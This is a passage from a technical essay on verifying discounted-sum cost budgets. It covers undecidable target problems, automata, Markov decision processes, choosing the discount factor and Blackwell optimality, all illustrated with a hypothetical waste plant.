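At this discount factor, each allowance has at most one possible cost. If the allowance is 1 or more, the cost must be 1, because a cost of 0 would make the next allowance at least 5/2, which is too large. If the allowance is below 1, the cost must be 0, because a cost of 1 would overshoot. If the allowance is strictly between 2/3 and 1, the attempt fails because a cost of 0 also makes the next allowance too large.

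With a target of 25/21, the allowances are 25/21, 10/21, 25/21, 10/21 and so on. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … therefore hits the target. With a target of 1/2, they are

1/2, 5/4, 5/8, 25/16, 45/32, 65/64, 5/128, 25/256, 125/512, 625/1,024, 3,125/2,048, 5,385/4,096, 6,445/8,192.

The last of these fractions is about 0.79, which is between 2/3 and 1, so no sequence has a discounted sum of exactly 1/2. Finding this out took twelve steps, and nothing about the earlier fractions indicates it.

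### Writing numbers in a fractional base

The costs in such a sequence are the digits of a number. In base 10, 3.56 means 3 + 5/10 + 6/100. In base 5/2, 1.0101… means 1 + (2/5)² + (2/5)⁴ + …, which is 25/21. The target problem is therefore to decide whether t can be written in base 1/λ with only the digits 0 and 1.

The digits of every fraction eventually repeat in a whole-number base, but they need not in base 5/2, because the denominators of the allowances can grow, as in the comparator example at λ = 2/3. For the target 25/21, the numerator left after subtracting the cost is always even, so multiplying by 5/2 leaves the denominator at 21. For the target 1/2, that numerator is always odd, so the denominator doubles at every step and no allowance occurs twice.

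If that calculation had never landed in the gap between 2/3 and 1, it would have gone on for ever, and the target would have had a solution that never repeats. Boker, Henzinger and Otop (2025) prove that once the denominator starts to grow in this way, it never stops. How soon a calculation fails, repeats or starts this growth depends on the target's denominator. But they don't know whether the calculation goes on for ever without repeating for any rational target at λ = 2/5. If there is no such target, one could settle every target at this discount factor by running the calculation until it fails or repeats.

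Such targets are rare, because each step rules out a fifth of the remaining range. A target picked at random survives 100 steps with a probability of about one in five billion. But a verifier has to give a definite answer about one particular target, and this probability doesn't provide one.

The growing denominators also limit the gaps between costs in a non-repeating solution. After a cost at step n, the denominator of the allowance is at most proportional to 2ⁿ, so an allowance above zero can't be smaller than roughly 1/2ⁿ. Every clean step multiplies it by 5/2, so the next cost must come within about 0.76n steps, plus a constant, or the allowance will become too large. So single tonnes released at steps 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can't have a rational discounted sum at λ = 2/5.

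Little else is known about fractional bases. Boker and colleagues quote the mathematician Nikita Sidorov as saying of 2/5 in base 3/2 that "virtually nothing is known about this expansion".

### From the target problem to automata

An algorithm for universality would also solve the target problem, because every instance of the target problem can be turned into a small automaton.

1. Subtract t(1 − λ) from every cost. A constant cost of t(1 − λ) adds up to t, so a sequence whose sum was s now has the sum x = s − t. It hits the target exactly when x = 0.

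2. Build an automaton with exactly two runs on each sequence. One run charges the adjusted costs, and the other charges the same amounts with the opposite sign. The automaton chooses between them at the start and can't switch later.

3. The two runs have the sums x and −x. The value of the sequence is the lower of the two, which is below 0 unless x = 0.

4. Ask whether every sequence has a value strictly below 0. The answer is "no" exactly when some sequence hits the target.

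For λ = 2/5 and t = 1/2, the amount to subtract is 3/10. One run assigns −3/10 to a 0 and 7/10 to a 1, and the other assigns 3/10 and −7/10. Since no sequence sums to 1/2, every sequence has a value strictly below 0. But to establish this, an algorithm has to determine that no sequence sums to 1/2, as the twelve steps above did.

If the target problem is undecidable, then so are universality with a strict threshold and the more general problem of strict inclusion. The construction doesn't give the same result for universality with "at most" instead of "below", because the automaton's value is never above 0 and the answer is always "yes". Nobody has a general algorithm for that version either, but this construction doesn't explain why.

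It isn't known whether an algorithm for the target problem would be enough to decide universality. Boker and colleagues prove that both versions of universality are decidable for a given threshold if no sequence of the automaton's weights has a discounted sum exactly equal to the threshold. In that case, after some fixed number of steps, the weights so far always determine which side of the threshold the sum will fall on. The algorithm can find this number and then only has to check sequences of events up to that length.

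### Which cases are solved

| Version of the target problem | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finite sequences | PSPACE | Adding zeros for ever makes them repeat |
| Infinite sequences that eventually repeat | PSPACE | The denominators must stay bounded |
| All infinite sequences, λ = 1/n for a whole number n | PSPACE | All allowances have a common denominator |
| Two weights in any order, λ ≥ 1/2 | Decidable by comparing t with two numbers | Every target in range has a solution |
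| Two weights in any order, λ < 1/2, 1/λ not whole | Open | A solution might never repeat |

The results for finite sequences, repeating sequences and λ = 1/n also hold with more than two weights and with a regular constraint. A regular constraint is any rule about the order of the weights that a finite-state machine can check.

The case λ ≥ 1/2 is easy because at least one cost is always possible. With costs of 0 and 1, a cost of 1 is possible when the allowance is at least 1, and a cost of 0 is possible when the allowance is at most λ/(1 − λ). When λ ≥ 1/2, λ/(1 − λ) is at least 1, so there is no gap between the two ranges. At λ = 0.99, for example, every target between 0 and 100 has a sequence that hits it. Extra cost values can close the gap at smaller factors. With costs of 0, 1 and 2 and λ = 2/5, every target from 0 to 10/3 has a sequence that hits it.

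A regular constraint can reopen the gap. Boker and colleagues give the example of λ = 2/3 with a cost of 0 required at every other step. The remaining steps have weights 1, 4/9, (4/9)² and so on, so this is the target problem at λ = 4/9, which is below 1/2. Similarly, at λ = 0.99, if the plant may open its outfall only at hours 0, 69, 138 and so on, the effective discount factor is 0.99⁶⁹, or about 0.4998, and the easy argument no longer applies. Automata routinely impose such constraints, because the current state determines which weights can come next. This is why universality can be hard at 0.99 even though the unconstrained target problem is trivial there.

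If a target has no solution, an algorithm can eventually confirm this. It tries every possible sequence of weights step by step and abandons a branch once the allowance becomes negative or too large. If there is no solution, every branch ends, and since each node has finitely many successors, the tree is finite by König's lemma and the search stops. The algorithm can also find a solution that eventually repeats, if one exists. It runs forever only when solutions exist but none of them eventually repeats.

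In a paper on random sequences, Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) use an example of such a case, with λ = 2/3, costs of 0 and 1, and a target of 3/2. No repeating sequence hits the target, but some sequence does, because λ is above 1/2 and the target is in range. That easy argument settles the question here, but nothing replaces it for smaller factors or when there is a constraint.

The paper, from September 2026, computes the probability that a random sequence hits the target but describes the original problem as still open. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (May 2026) also calls it open and shows that a problem about games with discounted payoffs is at least as hard. No solution seems to have appeared since.

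Some irrational discount factors are easier than rational ones. Boker proves that universality and inclusion are decidable whenever 1/λ is a Pisot number. A Pisot number is a number above 1 that solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients and a leading coefficient of 1, where all other solutions of the lowest-degree such equation have absolute values below 1. The golden ratio φ, about 1.618, is an example because it solves x² = x + 1, whose other solution is about −0.618.

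If 1/λ is the golden ratio φ and the costs and budget are whole numbers, every allowance has the form m + nφ for integers m and n. Replacing φ with about −0.618 gives a companion number. Each step subtracts the cost from the companion and multiplies the result by −0.618, so the companion stays bounded. Only finitely many pairs of m and n keep both the allowance and its companion within their limits, so a comparator needs only finitely many states. Here λ is about 0.618, which gives a slower decay than halving. The smallest Pisot number is about 1.325, so this method doesn't work for λ above about 0.755.

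### Functional automata and a corrected theorem

The solution for finite sequences settles some questions about functional automata. An automaton over finite sequences is functional if all accepting runs on the same sequence have the same value. Every deterministic automaton is functional, but a functional automaton can have several runs on the same sequence. At λ = 1/2, for example, one run could add one tonne immediately while another adds two tonnes at the next step.

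Boker and colleagues show that a PSPACE algorithm can decide whether a functional automaton gives some finite sequence a value of exactly t. Because all runs on a sequence have the same value, finding one accepting path with value t is enough. The automaton's transitions impose a regular constraint on the weights, so the search becomes a finite target problem.

This answered a question that Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin had left open in 2012. They could check in polynomial time whether every value is at most t, but not whether every value is strictly below t. The strict version holds exactly when every value is at most t and no sequence has the value t, and the new algorithm checks the second condition. To compare two functional automata, one can build a third whose value is the difference between theirs and compare that difference with 0.

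In 2015, Boker and colleagues claimed that the exact-value question is decidable for all nondeterministic automata over finite sequences. The 2025 version restricts the theorem to functional automata. In a general nondeterministic automaton, a sequence's value is the lowest value among its paths, so finding one path with value t doesn't prove that the sequence has value t.

The new version also corrects a bound on the length of solutions. The old bound was the denominator of the target, which can be too small. Suppose λ = 1/2, the possible costs are 0 and 2, and the target is 1. The shortest solution is 0, 2, which has two steps, but the target's denominator is 1. The corrected bound also depends on the weights, the discount factor and the size of the constraint.

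Anyone citing the result for automata should use the 2025 theorem itself, because the broader claim still appears in the introduction to that part of the paper and in the abstract in the official record of *The target discounted-sum problem* (2015).

### Iterated maps and Cantor sets

The rule for updating the allowance is a piecewise affine map, which applies a different linear formula on each of several intervals. At λ = 2/5, the map multiplies an allowance of up to 2/3 by 5/2, and it subtracts 1 first if the allowance is 1 or more. The reachability problem is to decide whether repeating such a map from one given point ever leads to another. It is undecidable in two or more dimensions. Kurganskyy and Potapov (2015) point out in *Reachability problems for PAMs* that the one-dimensional problem is open even with only two intervals. Boker and colleagues prove that if the target problem is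 undecidable, so is the one-dimensional reachability problem.

Kurganskyy and Potapov solve the reachability problem for a class of maps that includes those with the same slope on every interval. With a slope of 5/2, for example, the power of 2 in the current value's denominator can't shrink once it exceeds those in the map's constants. An algorithm can therefore stop when it also exceeds the power of 2 in the denominator of the point it is looking for. In the target problem, the algorithm must determine whether the allowance ever enters an interval, such as the gap between 2/3 and 1, and a large denominator doesn't rule that out.

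The targets that have a solution also form a well-known kind of fractal. The standard Cantor set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Removing middle fifths instead gives the set that corresponds to the target problem at λ = 2/5. The target 1/2 corresponds to the point 3/10, which is removed in the thirteenth round. An algorithm for the target problem would therefore decide which rational numbers belong to the middle-fifth set. Deciding membership in the standard set is already easy, because that set corresponds to base 3.

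### What the gap means for a reviewer

Most safety checks don't depend on the open questions. Exact algorithms still work at λ = 0.99 for finding the worst run, for deterministic automata and for games against the weather. The open questions concern claims such as "whatever the weather, some way of running the plant would have kept it within the budget" or, when both plants have nondeterministic models, "the new plant can always do at least as well as the old one".

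For universality, the difficulty comes from discounted sums that can equal the budget exactly or come arbitrarily close to it. Choosing a budget that no discounted sum equals avoids this difficulty, as with a budget of 1/2 at λ = 2/5. The plant at λ = 0.99 has no such budget between 0 and 100. With hourly costs of 0 and 1, every number in that range is the discounted sum of some sequence, so changing the budget from 10 to 10.0001 doesn't help.

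Stating a tolerance avoids the problem, because an approximate automaton is then enough. For example, the specification could accept either answer if the plant's lowest possible sum in the worst weather is between 10 and 10.01.

The tolerance is a discounted quantity. At λ = 0.99, an extra 0.01 in the sum corresponds to 0.01 tonnes in hour 0 but about 232 tonnes in hour 1,000. A reviewer should convert the tolerance into undiscounted harm at the dates that matter before calling it negligible.

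## Checking a policy in a probabilistic world model

Discounted-sum automata describe which runs are possible, but not how likely they are. A Markov decision process includes the probabilities, so a reviewer can calculate the average discounted sum under a policy, or the probability that the sum exceeds the budget. The average is easy to calculate at any rational discount factor λ, but the probability of exceeding the budget is much harder to calculate.

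### The expected discounted cost

Suppose the waste plant is either working or broken. A working plant releases nothing, but each hour it has a probability of 0.001 of being broken by the next hour. A broken plant releases one tonne an hour for ever. Write V(s) for the expected discounted sum from state s, c(s) for the cost of a step in s and P(s, s′) for the probability that s′ comes next. Under a fixed policy, V satisfies the Bellman equation

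V(s) = c(s) + λ × Σ P(s, s′)V(s′),

where Σ adds up the terms for all possible next states s′. This gives one linear equation for each state. At λ = 0.99 they are

V(broken) = 1 + 0.99 × V(broken)

V(working) = 0 + 0.99 × (0.999 × V(working) + 0.001 × V(broken)).

The solutions are V(broken) = 100 and V(working) = 9.01, so a plant that starts in working order meets an expected budget of 10. If a controller can choose between actions, the lowest achievable V satisfies the same equation with a minimum over actions on the right-hand side, and linear programming finds it exactly.

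Individual runs can differ greatly from the average. If the plant first breaks at step N, the discounted sum is 100 × 0.99ᴺ, which exceeds the budget of 10 when N is at most 229. This happens in 20.5% of runs. In about 1% of runs the plant breaks within ten hours, and the sum is more than nine times the budget. The other 79.5% of runs comply, although with probability 1 the plant also eventually breaks in those runs and then releases a tonne an hour for ever.

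An average can hide bad runs even without a discount. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy with an undiscounted cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the others. Its average cost is 10, which easily meets a limit of 25.

A strict enough limit on the expected discounted cost also bounds the probability of any unsafe step, much as the limit of Zhang and colleagues bounds the cost of single steps. If every unsafe step costs 1 and the expected discounted cost up to step T is at most δλᵀ, the probability of an unsafe step by then is at most δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives an equivalent correction. With λ = 0.99, T = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the cost limit is about two millionths.

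The paper's simpler version allows an average cost of δ/(T + 1) per step, with an error that vanishes as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.99, the guaranteed upper bound on the probability is 1.05δ for T = 10, which is close to the target. For T = 1,000 the bound is about 2,300δ, which guarantees nothing unless δ is below about 1/2,300.

### Why cutting runs short can fail

In the two-state plant, the date of the breakdown determines the whole sum, so the probability of exceeding the budget is easy to calculate. Most world models have far too many different runs for this, but examining only the first n steps gives bounds on the probability. If no step costs more than C, the remaining steps can add at most Cλⁿ/(1 − λ), so some runs are already certain to exceed the budget and others are certain to comply. The probability of the runs that are certain to exceed it is a lower bound, and adding the probability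 of the undecided runs gives an upper bound.

These bounds may never meet. Suppose a valve sticks when the plant starts up. It sticks shut with probability 1/2, leaks 0.1 tonnes an hour for ever with probability 1/4, and sticks fully open with probability 1/4, releasing one tonne an hour for ever. The three discounted sums at λ = 0.99 are 0, 10 and 100, so the probability of exceeding a budget of 10 is exactly 1/4.

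After 11 steps the open valve has exceeded the budget, and the lower bound is 1/4. After 230 steps the shut valve can no longer exceed it, and the upper bound falls to 1/2. The upper bound stays there because the leaking valve's remaining allowance is always 10, so its costs so far never rule out finishing above or below the budget. The gap between the bounds tends to the probability that a run lands exactly on the budget, which is 1/4 here.

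In September 2026, Bertrand and colleagues showed how to calculate this probability and subtract it from the upper bound. The two bounds then always converge, so the algorithm can stop when they are as close as the reviewer wants. For the valve, both bounds reach 1/4 after 230 steps.

### The probability of landing exactly on the budget

The target discounted-sum problem, which is unsolved, is to decide whether any run has a discounted sum exactly equal to a given number. Bertrand and colleagues solve the stochastic target discounted-sum problem, which is to find the probability of such runs in a finite Markov chain. A Markov chain is a world model without choices, and a policy with finite memory turns a Markov decision process into a Markov chain.

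Their solution separates the runs that hit the target into those with finitely many different suffix sums and those with infinitely many. A suffix sum is the discounted sum of the rest of the run, measured from the current step. On a run that hits the target, it equals the remaining allowance. The leaking valve belongs to the first group because its suffix sum is always 10. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the runs in the second group together have probability zero.

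The proof uses the fact that a finite Markov chain almost surely ends up in a group of states that it never leaves and in which every state can reach every other. Take the starting state in such a group and the value of the discounted sum that together have the highest probability, and suppose this probability is above zero. It is an average, over the possible next steps, of the probability that the rest of the sum equals the value still needed. None of the probabilities being averaged can be higher than the maximum, so they all equal it, and the same holds after any sequence of steps.

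Suppose some run in the group has a different sum. After n steps, the sum still needed and the sum the rest of the run produces differ by the original difference divided by λⁿ. This gap eventually exceeds the largest possible difference between two runs, which is a contradiction. So all runs from a given state in the group have the same sum, and a finite group can produce only finitely many suffix sums.

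A finite automaton can recognise the remaining runs. Costs are whole numbers, and λ = p/q and the target a/b are fractions in lowest terms. If a run hits the target and has only finitely many distinct suffix sums, they are all multiples of 1/(bp). The automaton updates the allowance at each step and permanently rejects the run if the new allowance is out of range or isn't a multiple of 1/(bp). The problem is then to find the probability, in the product of the automaton and the Markov chain, that a run is never rejected.

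For a plant that releases either zero or one tonne an hour, with λ = 99/100 and a budget of 10, the allowances are the 9,901 multiples of 1/99 between 0 and 100. The automaton has these plus the rejecting state, and it rejects every run within two steps. Some runs have a sum of exactly 10, but each has infinitely many different suffix sums, so their probability is zero whatever the transition probabilities are. Cutting runs short therefore works for this plant without any correction.

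This is consistent with the earlier result that a comparator for this budget needs infinitely many states. The comparator has to classify every run correctly, whereas the new automaton can misclassify a set of runs with probability zero.

The calculation takes pseudo-polynomial time. The number of states is at most proportional to bq² times the largest cost, so raising λ from 0.99 to 0.999 can increase it a hundredfold. A faster, polynomial-time test determines whether any exact sum has a positive probability. It calculates the lowest and highest sums from each state that the chain can settle in. If the two are equal for some state, at least one exact sum has a positive probability. In the two-state plant, both are 100 once the plant is broken. If engineers could repair the plant, the lowest and highest sums would differ, and no exact sum would have a positive probability.

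Bertrand and colleagues leave open how long it takes to approximate the exceedance probability. They also don't know whether this probability is always rational or whether an algorithm could calculate it exactly.

### When the policy isn't fixed

A designer may want an algorithm to find the policy as well as check it. Bertrand and colleagues can calculate the lowest probability with which any policy hits a target sum exactly, and the highest probability with which any finite-memory policy does. Both calculations take pseudo-polynomial time and produce a policy that needs no randomness. The second result extends to games in which the opponent has unlimited memory.

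Policies with finite memory cannot hit some targets. In the earlier example with λ = 2/3, costs of 0 and 1 and a target of 3/2, no repeating sequence hits the target. If the policy can choose each cost freely, it can succeed with probability 1 using infinite memory, but every policy with finite memory succeeds with probability 0. The example comes from *Multi-objective discounted reward verification in graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Forejt and Wojtczak, 2013), which shows that policies can need infinite memory outside the whole-number case.

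Computing the highest probability over all policies, including those with infinite memory, remains an open problem, because an algorithm for it would solve the original target problem. This matters little to someone checking a controller that runs on a real computer, which has finite memory. A safety reviewer is more likely to want the policy that minimises the probability of exceeding the budget. The new algorithm approximates that probability only in Markov chains, so it can evaluate a proposed policy but can't search for the best one.

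### Sorting sums into intervals

An exact search is possible in the whole-number case. In August 2026, Bertrand and colleagues introduced categorizer automata, which extend comparators from one threshold to several. A categorizer reads the costs of a run and determines which of n intervals contains the discounted sum.

A separate comparator for each threshold would also work, but the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of thresholds. Twenty comparators with five states each have up to 95 trillion combinations. The categorizer avoids this because one allowance and the step number determine all the other allowances. After k steps, the allowances for thresholds t₁ and t₂ differ by (t₂ − t₁)/λᵏ.

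The automaton soon doesn't need the step number either. Suppose λ = 1/2, costs are 0 or 1, and the thresholds are 1/2, 1 and 3/2. If the first cost is 1, the three allowances become −1, 0 and 1, so the run has already exceeded the first threshold. After three steps, neighbouring allowances are 4 apart, but the rest of the run can add at most 2, so at most one threshold is still undecided. The automaton then only has to store that threshold and its allowance. The total number of states grows linearly with the number of intervals and also depends on the largest cost and the largest denominator among the thresholds.

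One use is to find policies when the consequences of harm change suddenly at a threshold. A regulator might assign the plant a utility of 1 if the discounted sum is at most 1, 0.8 if it is above 1 but at most 3/2, and 0 above that. A tiny error in a sum near 3/2 can change the utility by 0.8, so approximating the sum isn't enough. The ordinary Bellman equation doesn't work on the plant's states alone, because the best action can depend on how much the plant has already released.

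Combining the decision process with a categorizer supplies this missing information. The expected utility is then a weighted sum of the intervals' probabilities, which an existing algorithm can maximise exactly. If complying with the budget has utility 1 and exceeding it has utility 0, the algorithm finds the policy most likely to comply. If the utility also changes gradually between jumps, the method divides the range into narrow intervals and finds a policy within any chosen margin of the best.

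The running time is pseudo-polynomial for both kinds of utility. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard even with λ = 1/2, three intervals and whole-number thresholds. In their proof, an agent's choices and fair coin flips alternately determine whether the next number from a list is included, and the agent has to make the total equal a target with certainty. Multiplying the number at step t by 2ᵗ cancels the discount. This makes the numbers very large, though still short to write in digits, so the proof doesn't rule out fast calculations for models with small costs.

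A categorizer exists for every choice of rational thresholds only if 1/λ is a whole number. At λ = 0.99, an approximate version might identify the right interval for sums that aren't too close to a threshold, but Bertrand and colleagues point out that the guarantee would not hold for utilities that jump at a threshold.

### Percentile limits with a tolerance

An older method works at any rational discount factor because it allows a margin of error. In *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) look for a policy that meets several probability limits at once. For the plant, these could be a discounted sum of at most 10 on 95% of runs and at most 50 on 99%. The limits can also apply to different kinds of harm, each with its own discount factor.

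An exact algorithm for all such queries would solve the target problem, because a policy must hit t exactly if one limit requires the sum to be at least t and another requires it to be at most t, both with probability 1. Randour and colleagues therefore allow the answer "unknown". A "yes" means that a suitable policy exists and the algorithm can construct it, and a "no" means that none exists. With a precision of ε, "unknown" means that some policy meets the limits if each budget is raised by 2ε, but none does if each is lowered by 2ε. For a budget of 10 and ε = 0.1, the uncertain range is from 9.8 to 10.2.

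The algorithm cuts every run at a point where the remaining steps can change the sum by at most ε/2, and rounds the sums so that it can merge similar histories. With λ = 0.99, releases of at most one tonne an hour and ε = 0.1, it cuts each run after 757 steps. Randour and colleagues note that the controller may do anything from then on. A policy that opens the outfall at hour 757 and never closes it is as good as one that keeps it shut, to within the chosen precision.

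### Exact answers about a discounted quantity

Greater precision doesn't change the weight of late harm. Compare the two-state plant with another that runs perfectly for 230 hours and then always breaks, releasing a tonne an hour for ever:

| Plant | Expected discounted sum | Probability of exceeding 10 | Expected release in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks with probability 0.001 each hour | 9.01 | 20.5% | about 7,760 tonnes |
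| Always breaks at hour 230 | 9.91 | 0 | 8,530 tonnes |

Both plants meet the budget of 10 in expectation, but only the second meets it on every run. A reviewer who compared the plants by their probability of exceeding the budget would prefer the second, even though it is certain to be broken at hour 230, when the first has about a 79% chance of still working.

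## Choosing the discount factor when discounting stays

The strongest reason to choose a particular discount factor λ is that the system may stop running. A discounted sum can then equal the expected undiscounted harm before the system stops, and engineers can estimate λ from the system's likely lifetime.

### The chance that the process continues

Suppose that after every step the process continues with probability λ and otherwise ends for good. Counting from step 0, which always happens, step t happens with probability λᵗ. If the ending doesn't depend on what the system does, step t adds λᵗcₜ to the expected total cost, so that total is the discounted sum, even though every cost that occurs counts in full. The expected number of steps is 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 at λ = 0.99. A budget of 10 then allows the plant to release ten tonnes on average before it closes.

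At one step an hour, λ = 0.99 means that the plant closes after about four days on average. An expected life of 20 years, or 175,200 hours, requires λ to be about 0.999994. A similar mismatch appears in biology. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) compare discounting across several fields and report that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those measured in people and animals.

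Even a correct lifetime isn't enough if the harm outlasts the process. The controller that stored 20 tonnes an hour and emptied the pond every 1,000 hours had a discounted sum of 0.86, compared with 2,000 for immediate release. But at λ = 0.99 the plant will almost certainly close before hour 1,000, and the waste will still be in the pond. Suppose the specification also counts whatever the pond contains at closure. A tonne stored at hour k then counts in full if the plant is running at hour k, whether the controller later empties the pond or the plant closes first. Its expected contribution to the sum is λᵏ, the same as if it had gone straight into the river, and the total is 2,000 again. The chance of closure therefore justifies discounting harm by when the system produces it, but not by when it arrives.

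The argument also fails if the policy affects when the process ends. If an explosion destroys the plant and the site then leaks for ten years, a sum that stops at the explosion leaves out most of the damage.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* deliberately makes the ending depend on the policy. Each violation lowers the probability that a notional process continues, and the constraint sets a minimum probability that this process survives until a random final step. The method suits operating limits, such as the torque on a simulated walker's joints, but it can't replace a budget. If one run in a hundred causes harm, that run lowers the survival probability by at most 0.01, however large the harm is. The paper proves that even in a model with two states and two actions, the survival probability can stay the same while the expected cost grows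 without limit.

### From a required horizon to λ

A designer who can't estimate a lifetime can start from a horizon. To keep a fraction f of the original weight at step T, solve λᵀ = f, which gives

λ = f^(1/T).

For large T, 1 − λ is approximately ln(1/f)/T.

| Horizon T | With hourly steps | 1 − λ for half weight at T | 1 − λ for 90% weight at T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | six weeks | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
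| 100,000 | 11 years | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

With this choice, every step before T has a weight of at least f, so a run whose discounted sum is within B does at most B/f undiscounted harm before T. If f = 0.9, postponing harm within the horizon can raise the total to at most a ninth above the budget.

The budget has to change with λ, and the usual conversion can go badly wrong. Suppose the plant will run for exactly 175,200 hours, the last hour should keep 90% of its weight, and the intended limit is 0.1 tonnes an hour. Then 1 − λ is about 6.0 × 10⁻⁷, and dividing 0.1 by it gives a budget of about 166,000 tonnes. A plant that releases a full tonne every hour for its whole life has a discounted sum of (1 − 0.9)/(1 − λ), which is the same number, so it complies with ten times the intended harm. The conversion assumes that the plant runs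 for ever, and 90% of the resulting budget belongs to hours after it has closed. The right budget for a life of T steps at a constant rate c is

c(1 − λᵀ)/(1 − λ),

or about 16,600 tonnes here. The guarantee then limits the lifetime total to about 18,500 tonnes, close to the intended 17,520.

### What a long horizon costs to compute

The standard method of repeated updates halves its error every 69 rounds when λ = 0.99, but only once every million rounds when λ is set so that step 1,000,000 has half weight.

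Other methods also slow down as λ approaches 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reports that one standard algorithm needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/(1 − λ), and that the complexity of some methods that learn without a model grows as the cube of 1/(1 − λ). Raising λ from 0.99 to the value that gives step 1,000,000 half weight multiplies 1/(1 − λ) by about 14,000 and its cube by about three trillion. These are growth rates of upper bounds, so a particular problem may be easier.

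A discount factor λ very close to 1 is a serious obstacle to learning, but much less of one to checking by a reviewer who has a complete finite model and can use linear programming. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that the running time of linear programming grows only polynomially with the number of digits in λ.

### When the best policy stops changing

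Sometimes λ only has to be close enough to 1. Suppose a controller minimises discounted harm and can either release one tonne now or let the problem grow into a release of 1,000 tonnes at step 1,000. At λ = 0.99, the later release counts as 0.043 tonnes, so the controller waits. The two options tie when λ¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1/1,000, or λ ≈ 0.9931. At any higher λ, the controller releases the single tonne now.

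A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor λ between some threshold below 1 and 1 itself, excluding 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has such a policy. For a fixed policy, the discounted sum from any state is a ratio of polynomials in λ, so the sums of two policies either agree at every λ or cross finitely many times. There are finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so there is a last crossing below 1, after which their ranking never changes.

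Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Finding this threshold by trial is risky because the optimal policy can change and then change back as the discount factor λ rises. In one of their examples, the first action earns 1, the second earns 6λ − 8λ² and the third earns (8/3)λ − (16/9)λ². The first action is best up to λ = 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2, except that the third ties with it at 3/4. They also prove that the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times, so a designer who gets the same policy at 0.99 and 0.999 hasn't shown that it stays the same at 0.9999.

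They therefore use the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the transition probabilities to derive a value of λ that is always high enough. With ten states, costs of 0 or 1 and probabilities in thousandths, their formula requires 1 − λ to be below 10⁻¹²⁰⁰. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) tightened the bound, and Allamigeon and colleagues tightened it again in October 2026. For the same model, the October 2026 formula only requires 1 − λ to be below about 5 × 10⁻³¹.

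In general, there is little room for further improvement. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a ten-state model of this size whose threshold is within about 10⁻²⁷ of 1. In the plant example, a shortcut saves one unit an hour, and nine events in a row, each with probability 1/1,000, lead to a state that costs one unit an hour forever. Taking the shortcut is optimal unless 1 − λ is below about 10⁻²⁷, even though a controller that keeps taking it will eventually cause the permanent harm with probability 1.

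Choosing a discount factor can be much easier in models without randomness. If the aim is only the best long-run average, Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson that any λ above 1 − 1/(8Wn³) is enough, where n is the number of states and W is the largest cost. With ten states and W = 1, this threshold is 0.999875. For tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a single factor below 1 preserves the undiscounted optimum in every task of any finite collection.

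The threshold may not exist if the world model allows a set of probability distributions for each action, as the models of Dalrymple and colleagues do. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that it exists if the sets are independent of each other and each has finitely many corners. For more general sets, *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) gives an example in which the best action keeps switching as λ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal.

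### Why the threshold doesn't carry over to a budget

Blackwell's result is about minimising or maximising a discounted sum, and a limit on one behaves differently. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 now but releases 20 tonnes at step 100, and the expected discounted release must be at most 10. The best policy takes the action with the highest probability p that satisfies

20pλ¹⁰⁰ ≤ 10.

At λ = 0.99, the agent can take the action every time. At 0.999 the highest permitted p is 0.553, and at 0.9999 it is 0.505. The highest permitted p approaches the undiscounted answer of 0.5 but differs from it at every λ below 1. Raising λ makes the specification more accurate here, but the best policy keeps changing however close λ gets to 1.

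Blackwell's proof compares finitely many deterministic policies, but the best policy under a constraint may have to be random. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which the best policy also depends on the probabilities of the starting states, so no single policy is best from every starting state. A reviewer should therefore not accept "λ is above the Blackwell threshold" as evidence that a budget prevents late harm.

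### Separate factors for reward and cost

*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) notes that when reward and cost have the same discount factor and the model is known and doesn't change, a designer loses nothing by considering only policies that depend only on the current state. If the two factors differ, an optimal policy of this kind may not exist, as Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) point out in *PROSH*. They add that designers often give the cost the higher factor because meeting the constraint matters most.

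A plant with a single state shows why memory helps. Each hour the controller either releases a tonne and earns 1, or releases nothing and earns nothing. The expected discounted total of tonnes released, with λ = 0.99, must be at most 10. A controller without memory has to release with the same probability every hour, and to meet this limit that probability can be at most 0.1.

| Reward's discount factor | Return without memory | A better schedule | Its return |
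|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | Release for 10 hours, then never again | 6.5 |
| 0.999 | 100 | Release nothing for 230 hours, then release for ever | 794 |

Early releases give the most reward per unit of budget if the reward has a lower discount factor than the cost. If the reward's factor is higher, late releases do, and the controller earns nearly eight times as much by deferring all harm. A designer should therefore avoid giving the cost a lower factor than the reward. Giving the cost the higher factor removes this incentive, but a policy can still avoid an expense today by causing a release that comes late enough to fit the budget.

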